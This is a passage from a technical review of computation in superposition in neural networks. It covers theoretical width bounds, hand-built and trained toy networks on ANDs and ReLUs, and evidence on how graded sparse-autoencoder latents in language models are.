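The bound applies to designs that can compute every list in the family, as Shi and colleagues note in their summary. A particular list with a simple pattern may take far fewer bits. The bound also doesn't contradict the random-subset layer in the previous section, which represents the ANDs of all pairs with fewer neurons, because the list of ANDs is selected by the read-offs, which aren't part of the layer's parameters.

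Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the lower bound. It uses order √m′ ln m′ neurons and a constant number of layers, makes no errors, and can serve as one stage of a deeper network. The main proof allows two active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v·2^v·ln m.

In the simplest case, each input feature appears in only one AND. The network assigns each AND a random set of neurons, and both inputs to the AND write to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons output 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, apart from interference with other sets. The network then averages over each set and writes the result to a new random set. A few steps with biases and ReLUs then turn values below 1/2 into 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1. If some features appear in many ANDs, the construction divides the ANDs into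 groups and treats the groups differently.

The width grows as √m′ here instead of m^(2/3) largely because each feature occupies fewer neurons, of order ln m instead of √(d/k), so each neuron adds up fewer read-offs. But one shared neuron can then shift a read-off by about 1/ln m, which is harmless when the cut-off is 1/2 but matters when levels are close together. For q levels, the number of neurons per feature would have to grow in proportion to q − 1. A rough calculation with the paper's noise formula then gives a width that grows as (q − 1)^(3/2).

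### Which bounds apply to graded features

The lower bound for boolean tasks also applies to networks that handle graded inputs. A graded feature can take the values 0 and 1, and every soft AND agrees with AND on those values. If a network computes a list of soft ANDs to within 1/2 on every input, thresholding its outputs therefore gives the corresponding boolean ANDs on boolean inputs. So the network needs at least as many parameters as the boolean task requires.

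This argument assumes that the network is accurate on boolean inputs. If feature strengths have a continuous distribution, inputs whose active features all equal exactly 1 have probability zero. A network could fail on all of these inputs and still be accurate on almost all others, so a guarantee about average error isn't enough to establish the bound.

The constructions don't transfer in the same way, because a network that is correct for feature values of 0 and 1 may give any output for values in between. In Adler and Shavit's construction, two features with value 0.7 produce 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which the clean-up sets to 0, so the network would treat the pair as absent. Adler and Shavit list as a limitation that their results don't fully capture the continuous nature of modern models.

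Counting parameters is also a poor guide to how much larger a network must be to handle graded features. If the network has to multiply each AND by one of ten possible output scales, specifying the scale adds only 3.3 bits to the 32 that identify the pair, so the lower bound barely rises. In the known constructions, however, the width rises as a power of the number of levels. It remains unclear how much of this increase is unavoidable.

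### Small networks with real-valued activations

Other researchers have tried to compute with graded values in superposition without rounding them. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) tried to fit many small neural networks, or circuits, into one large network. The circuits perform separate tasks and can have any real-valued activations, but only k of the T circuits receive a non-zero input at the same time.

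In place of rounding, they assume that each circuit tolerates a certain amount of noise. Adding noise of up to ε_max to the inputs of its neurons must change its later activations only slightly. The large network gives each circuit a random subspace of its activation space and represents each of the circuit's neurons by several of its own. It recovers a neuron's value by averaging over these copies. In their calculation, the main source of error is interference when a circuit reads its input. If each circuit has n parameters, the large network needs a number of parameters of order

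kTn/ε_max²,

leaving out a logarithm and factors for the size of the circuits' weights and activations. Halving the permitted noise therefore takes four times as many parameters.

The calculation was right for a single layer but underestimated the noise in deeper networks. A commenter on the post reported that the noise grew too much from layer to layer, and the post was later edited to acknowledge that some of the mathematics was wrong. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) published a corrected version in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

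The problem comes from the inactive circuits. Their activations are zero, but their weights are still part of the large network. Signals from active circuits spill into inactive ones, whose weights carry them back to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. If T circuits of width w share a large network of width d, this could multiply the error by √(Tw/d) per layer. Since Tw is the total number of circuit neurons, this is the same factor as the √(m/d) derived above for features.

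Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this growth by requiring inactive circuits to ignore small inputs. A neuron of the large network that serves only inactive circuits then outputs zero despite the noise, so only neurons that also serve an active circuit pass noise on. The embedding limits the remaining interference. Each circuit neuron has S copies, and two circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, so one circuit can shift another's read-off by at most 1/S of its own value. The network also changes which circuits share neurons from layer to layer.

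With these changes, the typical error in an active circuit is of order √(kT)·w/d. For 10,000 circuits of width 4, three of them active, in a large network of width 10,000, this is about 0.07. If errors must be small in every circuit on every input, the number of circuits can be at most of order d²/(k²w²), up to logarithmic factors. The number of parameters in the large network then limits the total number of circuit parameters, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

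The largest errors first appear in the second layer, because the designer can arrange the inputs to the first layer to avoid them. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that a small network trained with a single computing layer therefore doesn't have to learn to suppress these errors.

This construction does not correct the values in an active circuit, so their errors accumulate. If each layer adds an independent error of standard deviation σ and the circuit neither amplifies nor shrinks earlier errors, the total error after L layers has standard deviation σ√L. For example, an error of 0.07 per layer becomes about 0.2 after nine layers. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth when inactive features pass on their noise.

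Rounding to several levels would stop errors from accumulating, but it introduces its own error. A safety margin of 4.6 standard deviations (σ) requires levels about 14σ apart. Rounding evenly spread strengths to these levels causes a typical error of 4σ, as much as unrounded values accumulate over 16 layers. If errors only add up in this way, a shallow network preserves graded strengths better without rounding.

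Inactive circuits still need something like a threshold to suppress noise, but this also suppresses genuine inputs that are as weak as the noise, just as a ReLU with a negative bias does. A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, gives each circuit a separate "on-indicator", which the large network spreads over six pairs of neurons to make it more resistant to noise. Using more pairs would have broken the rule that two circuits share at most one neuron. A graded feature could similarly have one value for its presence and another for its strength. The network could then round the presence value at every layer while small errors accumulate in the strength value.

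## Small networks trained to compute on continuous features

Theorists hand-designed the constructions described so far. Researchers have also trained small networks on similar tasks, several of them with continuous feature values, to see what gradient descent finds. In most of these experiments, each feature has its own input and output, but the network has fewer hidden neurons than features. Computation in superposition then means computing more non-linear functions than there are hidden neurons.

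### The absolute-value network

After their storage experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature. They had first tried a task that only required copying the inputs through a layer of ReLUs, but the networks avoided the ReLUs' nonlinearity, for example by learning positive biases that kept every neuron in its linear range. Absolute value can't be computed that way because it needs two ReLUs per feature, as in |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

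Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The network was

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b),

and training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With three features and six neurons, the network learned the textbook solution of one neuron for each sign of each feature. The researchers then used 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When they were sparse, many neurons served several, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. Neurons for the most important features tended to remain dedicated to them.

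Elhage and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in one network and named it asymmetric superposition. In their example, a neuron reads one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and writes to the two outputs with the reciprocal weights, 1/2 and 2. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the neuron's value is 2. This adds the correct 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If only the second feature is active, at −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and wrongly adds 1/4 to the first. A second neuron corrects the larger error. It responds to the first feature and inhibits the second output enough to make that output's total negative, which the output ReLU sets to zero.

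This inhibition works at any strength of the first feature, because it grows in proportion to that feature, as the interference does. It can also mask the second feature when both are active. If the inhibiting neuron subtracts 5 for every unit of the first feature, the second output loses a net 1 per unit, so a first feature at full strength hides the second completely.

The experiment shows that superposition occurs but doesn't show how much it helps. Elhage and colleagues note that they can't compare losses between sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Each feature also counted 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the 20 most important features made up about 99% of the total weight. Computing more than 20 features could therefore improve the loss only slightly.

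### Functions that scale with their input

Absolute value and ReLU suit continuous features because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For example, tripling x triples both |x| and ReLU(x). A network of ReLUs without biases has the same property, so if it gives the right outputs when a feature is active alone at 1 and at −1, it also does so at every strength in between. By contrast, the AND neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) has a bias, so it works only when its inputs are at a particular scale.

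This property also makes such tasks a weak test of how networks handle feature strength. If one feature is active at a time and the network has no biases, the error is proportional to the feature's strength. Replacing one distribution of strengths that is symmetric around zero with another then multiplies the expected loss by a constant, so the best network stays the same. The distribution matters only on inputs where several features are active together.

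### The compressed-computation task

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The model seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

Each of the 100 features is non-zero with a small probability p, in which case its value is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives every feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a residual connection adds the original vector to their output. The network reads each output along the corresponding feature's direction. The target for each feature is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons should only have to supply ReLU(x).

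The obvious solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an expected squared error of 1/6 when it is active, since the error averages 1/3 for positive values and is zero for negative ones. The average loss over all 100 features is therefore 0.0833. The trained network treated all the features alike and reached a lower loss, about 0.06 according to a blog post on the same experiments. Braun and colleagues thought that the network's solution might depend less on sparsity than expected, and that "compressed computation" might therefore be subtly different from computation in superposition.

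### The mixing matrix

The 100 random directions in the model aren't exactly perpendicular. Their overlaps are typically about 0.03, so the residual connection adds a little of each active feature to every other feature's output, and the neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues show that the model is equivalent to a single layer without a residual connection, trained on the target

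ReLU(x) + Mx.

The mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed, and zeros on the diagonal.

They then varied M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Random matrices that didn't come from any embedding restored the advantage, and the loss fell as the standard deviation of M's entries increased, up to about 0.03. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it with M = 0, to test whether mixing only helps training find a good solution that would also work without it. The loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution.

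The reason the extra term in the target makes the task easier is simplest to see with one active feature. For positive strengths, 50 neurons without biases multiply the input by a fixed matrix of rank at most 50. Without mixing, this matrix has to approximate the 100 × 100 identity. Because the identity stretches all directions equally, the squared error of any rank-50 approximation is at least half of the identity's total squared size, which corresponds to a loss of exactly 0.0833. The obvious solution already reaches this minimum, so sharing neurons cannot reduce the squared error further.

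With mixing, the neurons have to approximate I + M instead, which stretches some directions more than others. They can keep the 50 directions it stretches most and lose less than half. For networks with non-negative input weights, a rough calculation gives a loss of about 0.064, close to the observed 0.06. Mixing raises the obvious solution's loss to about 0.116. Consistent with this account, the trained networks' input weights were mostly non-negative, and their neurons read and wrote mainly along the 50 directions that I + M stretches most.

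Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully reverse-engineer the network. They built weights from a factorisation of M alone, which achieved a loss below 0.0833 for a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network's loss. There is still strong evidence that the advantage comes from mixing, because the advantage disappears whenever they remove M.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

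A commenter on the blog post suggested that computation in superposition might appear if the labels were more discrete or the loss punished large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss, minimising the average fourth power of the error instead of its square. They also removed the residual connection, which makes M zero. The network again had 100 inputs, 50 ReLUs without biases and 100 outputs. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average.

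Trained on squared error, this network learned half of the 100 features almost perfectly and did not learn the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The standard deviation of the features' errors was 0.999 times their mean for squared error and 0.031 times their mean for the fourth power. This ratio stayed between 0.028 and 0.046 for every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

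The following table compares fourth-power losses, with the trained network's loss set to 1.

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Trained on the fourth power | 1 |
| Hand-designed code, best version | 1.12 |
| Computes 50 features, adds a constant offset to the other 50 | 26 |
| Computes 50 features, ignores the other 50 | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The trained network gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 on the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 on the others, and the output weights approximately invert the input weights. In one test, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword of the same size. The second feature's output was then always the strongest.

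The binary code can still represent continuous features, because the set of active neurons identifies the feature and their level of activity gives its strength. But the small negative weights add a kind of threshold. When one feature is at full strength and another is at strength s, the neurons that belong only to the weaker feature's codeword receive an input of about 0.34s − 0.02, which is negative when s is below 0.06. A strong feature can therefore switch off most of a very weak feature's codeword, but a weak feature that is active alone still activates its neurons.

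Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions and got practically the same solution. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the errors were again evenly distributed, with a ratio of 0.06. They didn't check whether this larger network used the same kind of code.

### Why the two results agree

The two papers, which share an author, are consistent with each other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirm that removing the mixing and keeping squared error produces the solution that ignores half the features. Their network spreads its errors differently, and whether this is an improvement depends on the loss.

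Suppose a single feature is active at strength 1 and a network returns it at strength t. If 50 neurons treat all 100 features alike, the rank argument above implies that the other 99 outputs receive interference with a total squared size of at least t². When the interference equals this minimum and is spread evenly, the total squared error is (1 − t)² + t², and the sum of the fourth powers of the errors is (1 − t)⁴ + t⁴/99. The table below gives both totals for three networks, averaged over features.

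| Network | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 50 features exactly, ignores 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Returns all 100 at half strength | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Returns all 100 at 0.81 of their strength | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Squared error can't be lower than 0.50 here, so sharing neurons brings no benefit. Fourth-power error heavily penalises the error of 1 on an ignored feature but barely penalises many errors of about 0.08. The fourth-power error is lowest at t = 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that their network returns a lone feature at about 0.81 of its true strength, and they explain this shrinkage as a way to limit interference. The idealised calculation predicts an almost 90-fold advantage over ignoring half the features, while they measured a 28-fold advantage. Real codewords spread interference less evenly than the calculation assumes, and several features are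 often active together.

By Bhagat and colleagues' measure, the network trained on the fourth power would therefore do about 38% worse than the obvious solution on inputs with one active feature. It still approximates 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, so it meets the usual definition of computation in superposition. How useful these approximations are depends on the dynamic range. Interference is typically at least a tenth as large as the signal that causes it, since a total squared interference of t² over 99 outputs gives a root mean square of about t/10 per output. The output for a feature at strength 0.1 therefore looks much like interference from another feature at full strength.

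The absolute-value network shared neurons even though it was trained on squared error. A likely reason is that its output ReLU removes negative interference before the loss is computed. The compressed-computation network has linear outputs, so all interference adds to its loss.

### A network trained on the universal AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with boolean inputs on the universal AND task, which Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. The standard version had 100 inputs, with exactly three active at a time, followed by 1,000 ReLUs and a linear read-off for the AND of each pair. Newgas weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two active features contributed equally to the loss, because pairs with neither feature active would otherwise have dominated it.

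In the trained networks, each neuron's input weights took roughly two values, in a typical case about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Each neuron therefore depends on every input, whereas each neuron in the construction by Hänni and colleagues depends on only a random subset.

For any two features, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on those features. The read-off adds the averages of the groups with matching signs and subtracts the averages of the groups with opposite signs. This is nearly the same as the four-group read-off for the random-subset layer, but here training on boolean inputs was enough to produce it.

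Newgas didn't test graded inputs, but the formulas for the four groups also apply to them. The following table compares the formulas' output with two soft ANDs, using the typical weights above, a bias of 0.05 and no other active features.

| Strengths | Learned circuit | Minimum | Łukasiewicz AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
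| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The learned circuit's output is close to the minimum of the two feature values except for very weak pairs, and a single strong feature doesn't trigger it. The last row applies the neuron's formula outside its usual range. Other active features would add noise, which the read-off reduces by averaging over neurons. So a circuit trained only on zeros and ones can work over a fairly wide range of strengths.

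Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues when few features are active. With s active features and d neurons, the variance of the dense circuit's read-offs is of order s²/d, compared with s/√d for the sparse construction, apart from logarithmic factors. The argument is approximate and concerns large networks. In networks of the size Newgas trained, the formula by Hänni and colleagues would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs, so their construction wouldn't be sparse either.

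The trained network is more like their other construction, the layer with random weights. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the read-offs, a similar pattern appeared. Learning two-valued weights reduced the loss by only a constant factor. Networks with 10,000 neurons also shared neurons between pairs of inputs, although 4,950 would have been enough to give each pair its own. With ten or more active features, training often failed to find the circuit, and some networks learned read-offs proportional to the sum of the two inputs.

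### Networks trained on boolean formulas

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether training produces anything like Adler and Shavit's construction, in which both inputs to an AND write to the same set of neurons. They trained networks to evaluate one formula, an OR of several ANDs, and give a single true-or-false output.

In one example, 16 inputs formed eight pairs, and the hidden layer had 16 neurons. The two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights on the neurons that contributed positively to the output. One pair shared six such neurons and another shared four, and the sets for different pairs overlapped. Each neuron computed a soft AND of the form ReLU(x + y − b), with a learned bias b. The construction predicts these shared sets, but the trained network also used neurons that the construction lacks. These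 extra neurons responded when only one member of a pair was present and counted against the answer "true".

The match is limited evidence about superposition because this network had twice as many neurons as pairs and could have given each pair its own neuron. In larger experiments, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons to compute ANDs of four variables. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, and Adler and colleagues say the networks did not really achieve superposition.

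They explain this limit by counting positive weights. A neuron can distinguish four variables in the same AND from four in different ANDs only if many of its weights are negative, and in practice about half were. With j neurons, ℓ inputs and n ANDs, this leaves room for about jℓ/(16n) neurons per AND with positive weights on all four of its variables. Errors appeared when this number fell below about two. An AND of two variables needs fewer positive weights, and networks trained on such ANDs could handle many more of them.

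### Strength in the input but not in the output

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network to identify only which features were active in continuous inputs. Each input was a sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each multiplied by a random positive weight. The target was a probability distribution that gave these tokens equal probability, regardless of their weights.

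The network assigned each token a binary code over its neurons, much like the codewords in the fourth-power experiment. The values on the active codes varied widely before the hidden layer but fell within a narrow range after it. A token received high probability if all the neurons in its code were active. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports an absent item as present.

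Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the two networks are similar. Both received continuous inputs and learned binary codes, but one had to preserve strengths and the other had to ignore them. A binary pattern in the weights is therefore not evidence that a network treats feature values as boolean. Gibson also trained a network to give the active tokens any specified unequal probabilities, and reports that its hidden layer was the same. This suggests that a network can first identify the active features and adjust their values separately. His post only partly explains how the trained network works and presents no evidence that language models use this method.

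### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to switch feature values from boolean to continuous while keeping everything else fixed. The experiments above also differ in target, loss and architecture, as the following table shows.

| Experiment | Active values | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | −1 to 1 | Absolute value | Squared error, weighted |
| Bhagat and colleagues | −1 to 1 | ReLU, with or without mixing | Squared error |
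| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | −1 to 1 | ReLU | Fourth power and others |
| Gibson | Varying, positive | Which features are active | Divergence between distributions |
| Newgas | 1 | AND of every pair | Squared error, weighted |
| Adler and colleagues | 1 | OR of several ANDs | Cross-entropy |

The ReLU task would be easy to adapt to on/off values, but it isn't the most informative choice. Active features would have to be −1 or 1, because ReLU leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so a task with only those inputs wouldn't require a non-linear function. As explained above, when only one feature is active, the best network without biases is the same for these values as for continuous ones. Any difference would have to come from inputs with several active features, which make up about 60% of inputs when 100 features are each active with probability 0.02.

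A universal AND task would test strength more directly. Researchers could draw active values uniformly between a and 1 and train separate networks for several values of a, starting with the boolean case a = 1. Because AND has no single graded version, they would need at least two targets, such as min(x, y) and an indicator that both features are present, which both equal AND when a = 1. They would keep the number of neurons, the sparsity and the loss the same within each series, and could also test each network on the values used to train the others. Values of a on both sides of 1/2 would be especially informative, because below 1/2 an AND neuron with a bias of −1 no longer responds to the weakest pairs.

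## How graded language-model features are

In toy experiments, researchers choose the feature values. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so most evidence about how strongly they activate comes from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

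An active latent can usually take many positive values, and researchers often interpret a higher value as a stronger presence of some property. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses latents for statistical tests on text, describes the size of an activation as poorly understood. By default, its method records only whether a latent is active.

### What an activation can reflect

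A latent's activation depends on the projection of the model's activation vector onto some direction w. This projection can vary for at least five reasons. The simplest is that the feature itself varies in intensity. For example, a latent for anger may be more active on a furious letter than on a mildly irritated one.

A second possibility is that the activation reflects the model's confidence, in which case a feature could be graded even if the property it represents is not. A text either is or isn't in French, but the single word "table" could be French or English. The model's feature for French might activate weakly on that word and more strongly as more French words follow.

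If the activation vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, every read-off doubles too, and the relative strengths of the features stay the same.

The last two reasons involve other features. Interference comes from many small overlaps between w and the directions of unrelated features. A latent can also merge a few features if w has a large overlap with each of them. If w lies halfway between the perpendicular directions of two boolean features, the read-off is 0.71 when one is present and 1.41 when both are, so two on/off features produce a latent with two nonzero levels.

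The following table lists observations that would separate the five explanations.

| Reason for variation | What weakly activating texts have in common | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The property, to a small degree | Change the degree and keep the property certain |
| Confidence | Ambiguity about the property | Add words that settle the question |
| Vector length | The property, and weak activations of other latents | Rescale all vectors to the same length |
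| Interference | Little or nothing | Keep the property and change the rest of the text |
| Merged features | A different property from strongly activating texts | Look for separate directions, for example with a larger dictionary |

Another test is to label texts by hand and count how many have the property at each level of activation. Nearly all weakly activating texts should have the property if the latent measures its intensity, but only some should if the latent measures confidence that the property is present. Several explanations may hold for the same latent, so a test that supports one doesn't exclude the others.

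*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that adding an adjective to a prompt containing a noun turns off some of the latents that were active without it. If such a latent represents a property of the noun that the adjective leaves unchanged, the property's intensity can't explain why the latent turns off. Interference or competition between latents could explain it, but so could a real change in how the model represents the phrase.

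### What activation distributions would show

The distribution of a latent's activations can also help show whether a feature is graded. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and twelve other active features, interference had a standard deviation of 0.11. With a boolean feature of strength 1, four fifths of the activations would therefore fall between 0.86 and 1.14. The 90th percentile would be 1.3 times the 10th, compared with 9 times for strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and 22 times for exponentially distributed strengths.

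Many studies sort a latent's activations into deciles, ten groups of equal size ordered by strength. This hides the shape of the distribution, because activations in the lowest decile might be almost as strong as those in the highest or only a twentieth as strong.

Other studies select tokens by their strength relative to the latent's maximum. In one of its evaluations, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) highlights only tokens above 60% of the maximum for one kind of explanation and above 30% for another. If activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, the largest of 1,000 activations averages about 7.5 times the mean. With that value as the maximum, a 60% threshold would keep about 1% of the active tokens, and a 30% threshold about 11%. An explanation can therefore fit the highlighted tokens well but describe only a small part of the latent's activity.

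### Strong and weak activations

To measure interpretability, researchers usually ask a language model to explain a latent in words and then test the explanation on new texts. In the detection test, a judge decides whether a text activates the latent. In the fuzzing test, the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens do. Neither test measures how strongly the latent activates.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined which examples produce the best explanations of latents in a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Explanations scored significantly higher when they were based on examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. Weak activations therefore contain information that the strongest don't, though that information could be about a feature's intensity or about a second feature merged into the same latent.

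Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, left out the explanation step. They showed a judge five short texts, four that activated a latent to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it, and asked which was the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The latents came from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and each SAE kept the 32 largest read-offs on each token.

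Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents and averaged 65% accuracy, rising to 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). The weakest activations were the hardest to interpret, as Templeton and colleagues had found. Accuracy on them was still better than chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75% even in the lower deciles.

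*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that, in its top seven activation deciles, fires inside documentation strings in Python code. In the lower deciles, it also fires in a wide range of texts unrelated to code. These low activations look more like interference or merged features than a weaker form of the same property.

### Does activation order match a judge's ranking?

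Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) introduced the "sort" evaluation at Anthropic in *Circuits Updates*. A judge sees the strongest examples for two latents and then a new text, and decides which latent the text is more likely to activate. The evaluation measures whether a latent's weaker examples resemble its strongest ones, and whether related latents have distinguishable meanings. Despite its name, it doesn't test order.

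Lindsey and colleagues' second evaluation, called "contrastive", uses pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a concept such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge predicts which sentence activates a given latent. They scored the judge's answers in two ways, first weighting them all equally and then weighting each by the latent's activation relative to its maximum. The second score gives strong activations more weight, but it doesn't test whether stronger activations mean more of the property the latent represents.

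They developed the contrastive test because latents often fired on one sentence but not on another that seemed to fit equally well. A "flower" latent, for example, might fire on one kind of flower but not another. If a latent doesn't fire on a clear case of the property it supposedly represents, its activation can't reliably measure that property's intensity.

The same update compared six SAE designs on a medium-sized model, with about 260,000 latents in the standard version. Designs that correct shrinkage, some of which also remove weak activations, did better than the ordinary L1 version and about as well as each other. The evaluations were probably too coarse to detect the small differences between them.

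Simulation scoring comes closer to testing the order of activation strengths. A judge uses a latent's explanation to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reports little difference in this score between JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs.

However, the correlation depends on both whether a latent is active and how strongly. If a latent is rarely active and its strengths when active are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a judge that identifies the active tokens perfectly but assigns them all the same strength would reach a correlation of 0.87. If the strengths were exponentially distributed, it would reach 0.71. Testing whether the judge orders active tokens correctly by strength would require calculating the correlation on those tokens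 only.

The choice of judge and prompt also affects the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that such choices account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores. Its simulation prompt requires a language model to convert a verbal explanation into a number from 0 to 10.

Paulo and Belrose ran a more direct test in which all five texts activated the same latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If latents were boolean and had a single meaning, the judge should do no better than chance. If they measured a degree or intensity, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and a strong example among weak ones should be about as easy to find as a weak example among strong ones.

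The results fit neither prediction. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 51% of the time when the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other four examples came from the highest. When the other four came from a low decile, it almost never beat the 20% expected from guessing, and with a strong intruder among weak examples, its accuracy was only about 13%.

Weak examples may have so little in common that the strong one, which shows the property most clearly, seems the least out of place. Interference and merged features would both have this effect. If the examples differed only in intensity, and a judge could see the difference in the text, the strong one should stand out, like a furious letter among four mildly irritated ones.

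The judge's average accuracy of 51% shows that at least about two fifths of latents differ between their strongest and weakest activations, since a judge that was perfect on 39% of latents and guessed on the rest would reach the same average. The true share is probably higher, because the judge was far from perfect. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both boolean and monosemantic (having a single meaning), which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The test also gave no clear evidence of latents that measure intensity consistently, though Paulo and Belrose think some probably exist.

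They also compared texts with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The model could hardly distinguish any decile except the highest. They suspect that an activation's strength depends mostly on the token that triggers it, while the surrounding text is similar across deciles.

### How many bits an activation needs

If strengths carry little information, rounding them to a few levels should do little harm. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else. The message lists which latents are active and how strong each one is. With D latents in the dictionary, L₀ of them active and B bits for each strength, its length is at most about

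L₀(B + log₂ D) bits.

The paper illustrates the formula with an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token. Assuming B = 7, the message takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision. The strengths account for about a third of the message.

The seven bits are an assumption, not a measurement on GPT-2. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested precision on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, where rounding to about five bits per active latent changed the mean squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a permitted error of 0.015.

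A simple calculation suggests that fewer bits might be enough. It assumes that strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that the levels divide this range evenly, and that errors in different latents don't affect each other. The table below shows the squared rounding error as a share of the total squared strength, along with the length of the GPT-2 message.

| Bits per strength | Levels | Error from rounding | Bits per token |
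|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 950 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 1,015 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6% | 1,080 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.4% | 1,145 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.002% | 1,405 |

The GPT-2 SAE left 7% of the variance unexplained, so by this estimate a fourth bit would make little difference to the total error. Exponentially distributed strengths would need somewhat more bits.

The formula also suggests that it is fairer to compare boolean and graded dictionaries at equal message length than at equal numbers of active latents. Without strengths, the 1,405 bits would be enough to identify about 96 active latents instead of 65, so allowing both dictionaries the same number of active latents gives the graded one a longer message.

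*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of all activations as its measure instead. On this measure, one latent at strength 2 counts as much as two at strength 1. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, the pair takes more bits because the message has to identify both latents. The number of bits needed for reconstruction also doesn't show how many of those bits the model uses.

### Codebook features

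Before these studies, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had tried to remove feature strength from a network. They replaced the output vector of a layer component with the sum of the k vectors, called codes, that were closest to it in direction from a large learned codebook. They added each code at a fixed size, so the sum did not pass on the original vector's length or how similar it was to each code. They did this partly because of an earlier concern that weak neuron activations could "smuggle" information between layers even if strong activations looked interpretable.

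Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to work with the codebooks. The following table gives some of the results for a 410-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
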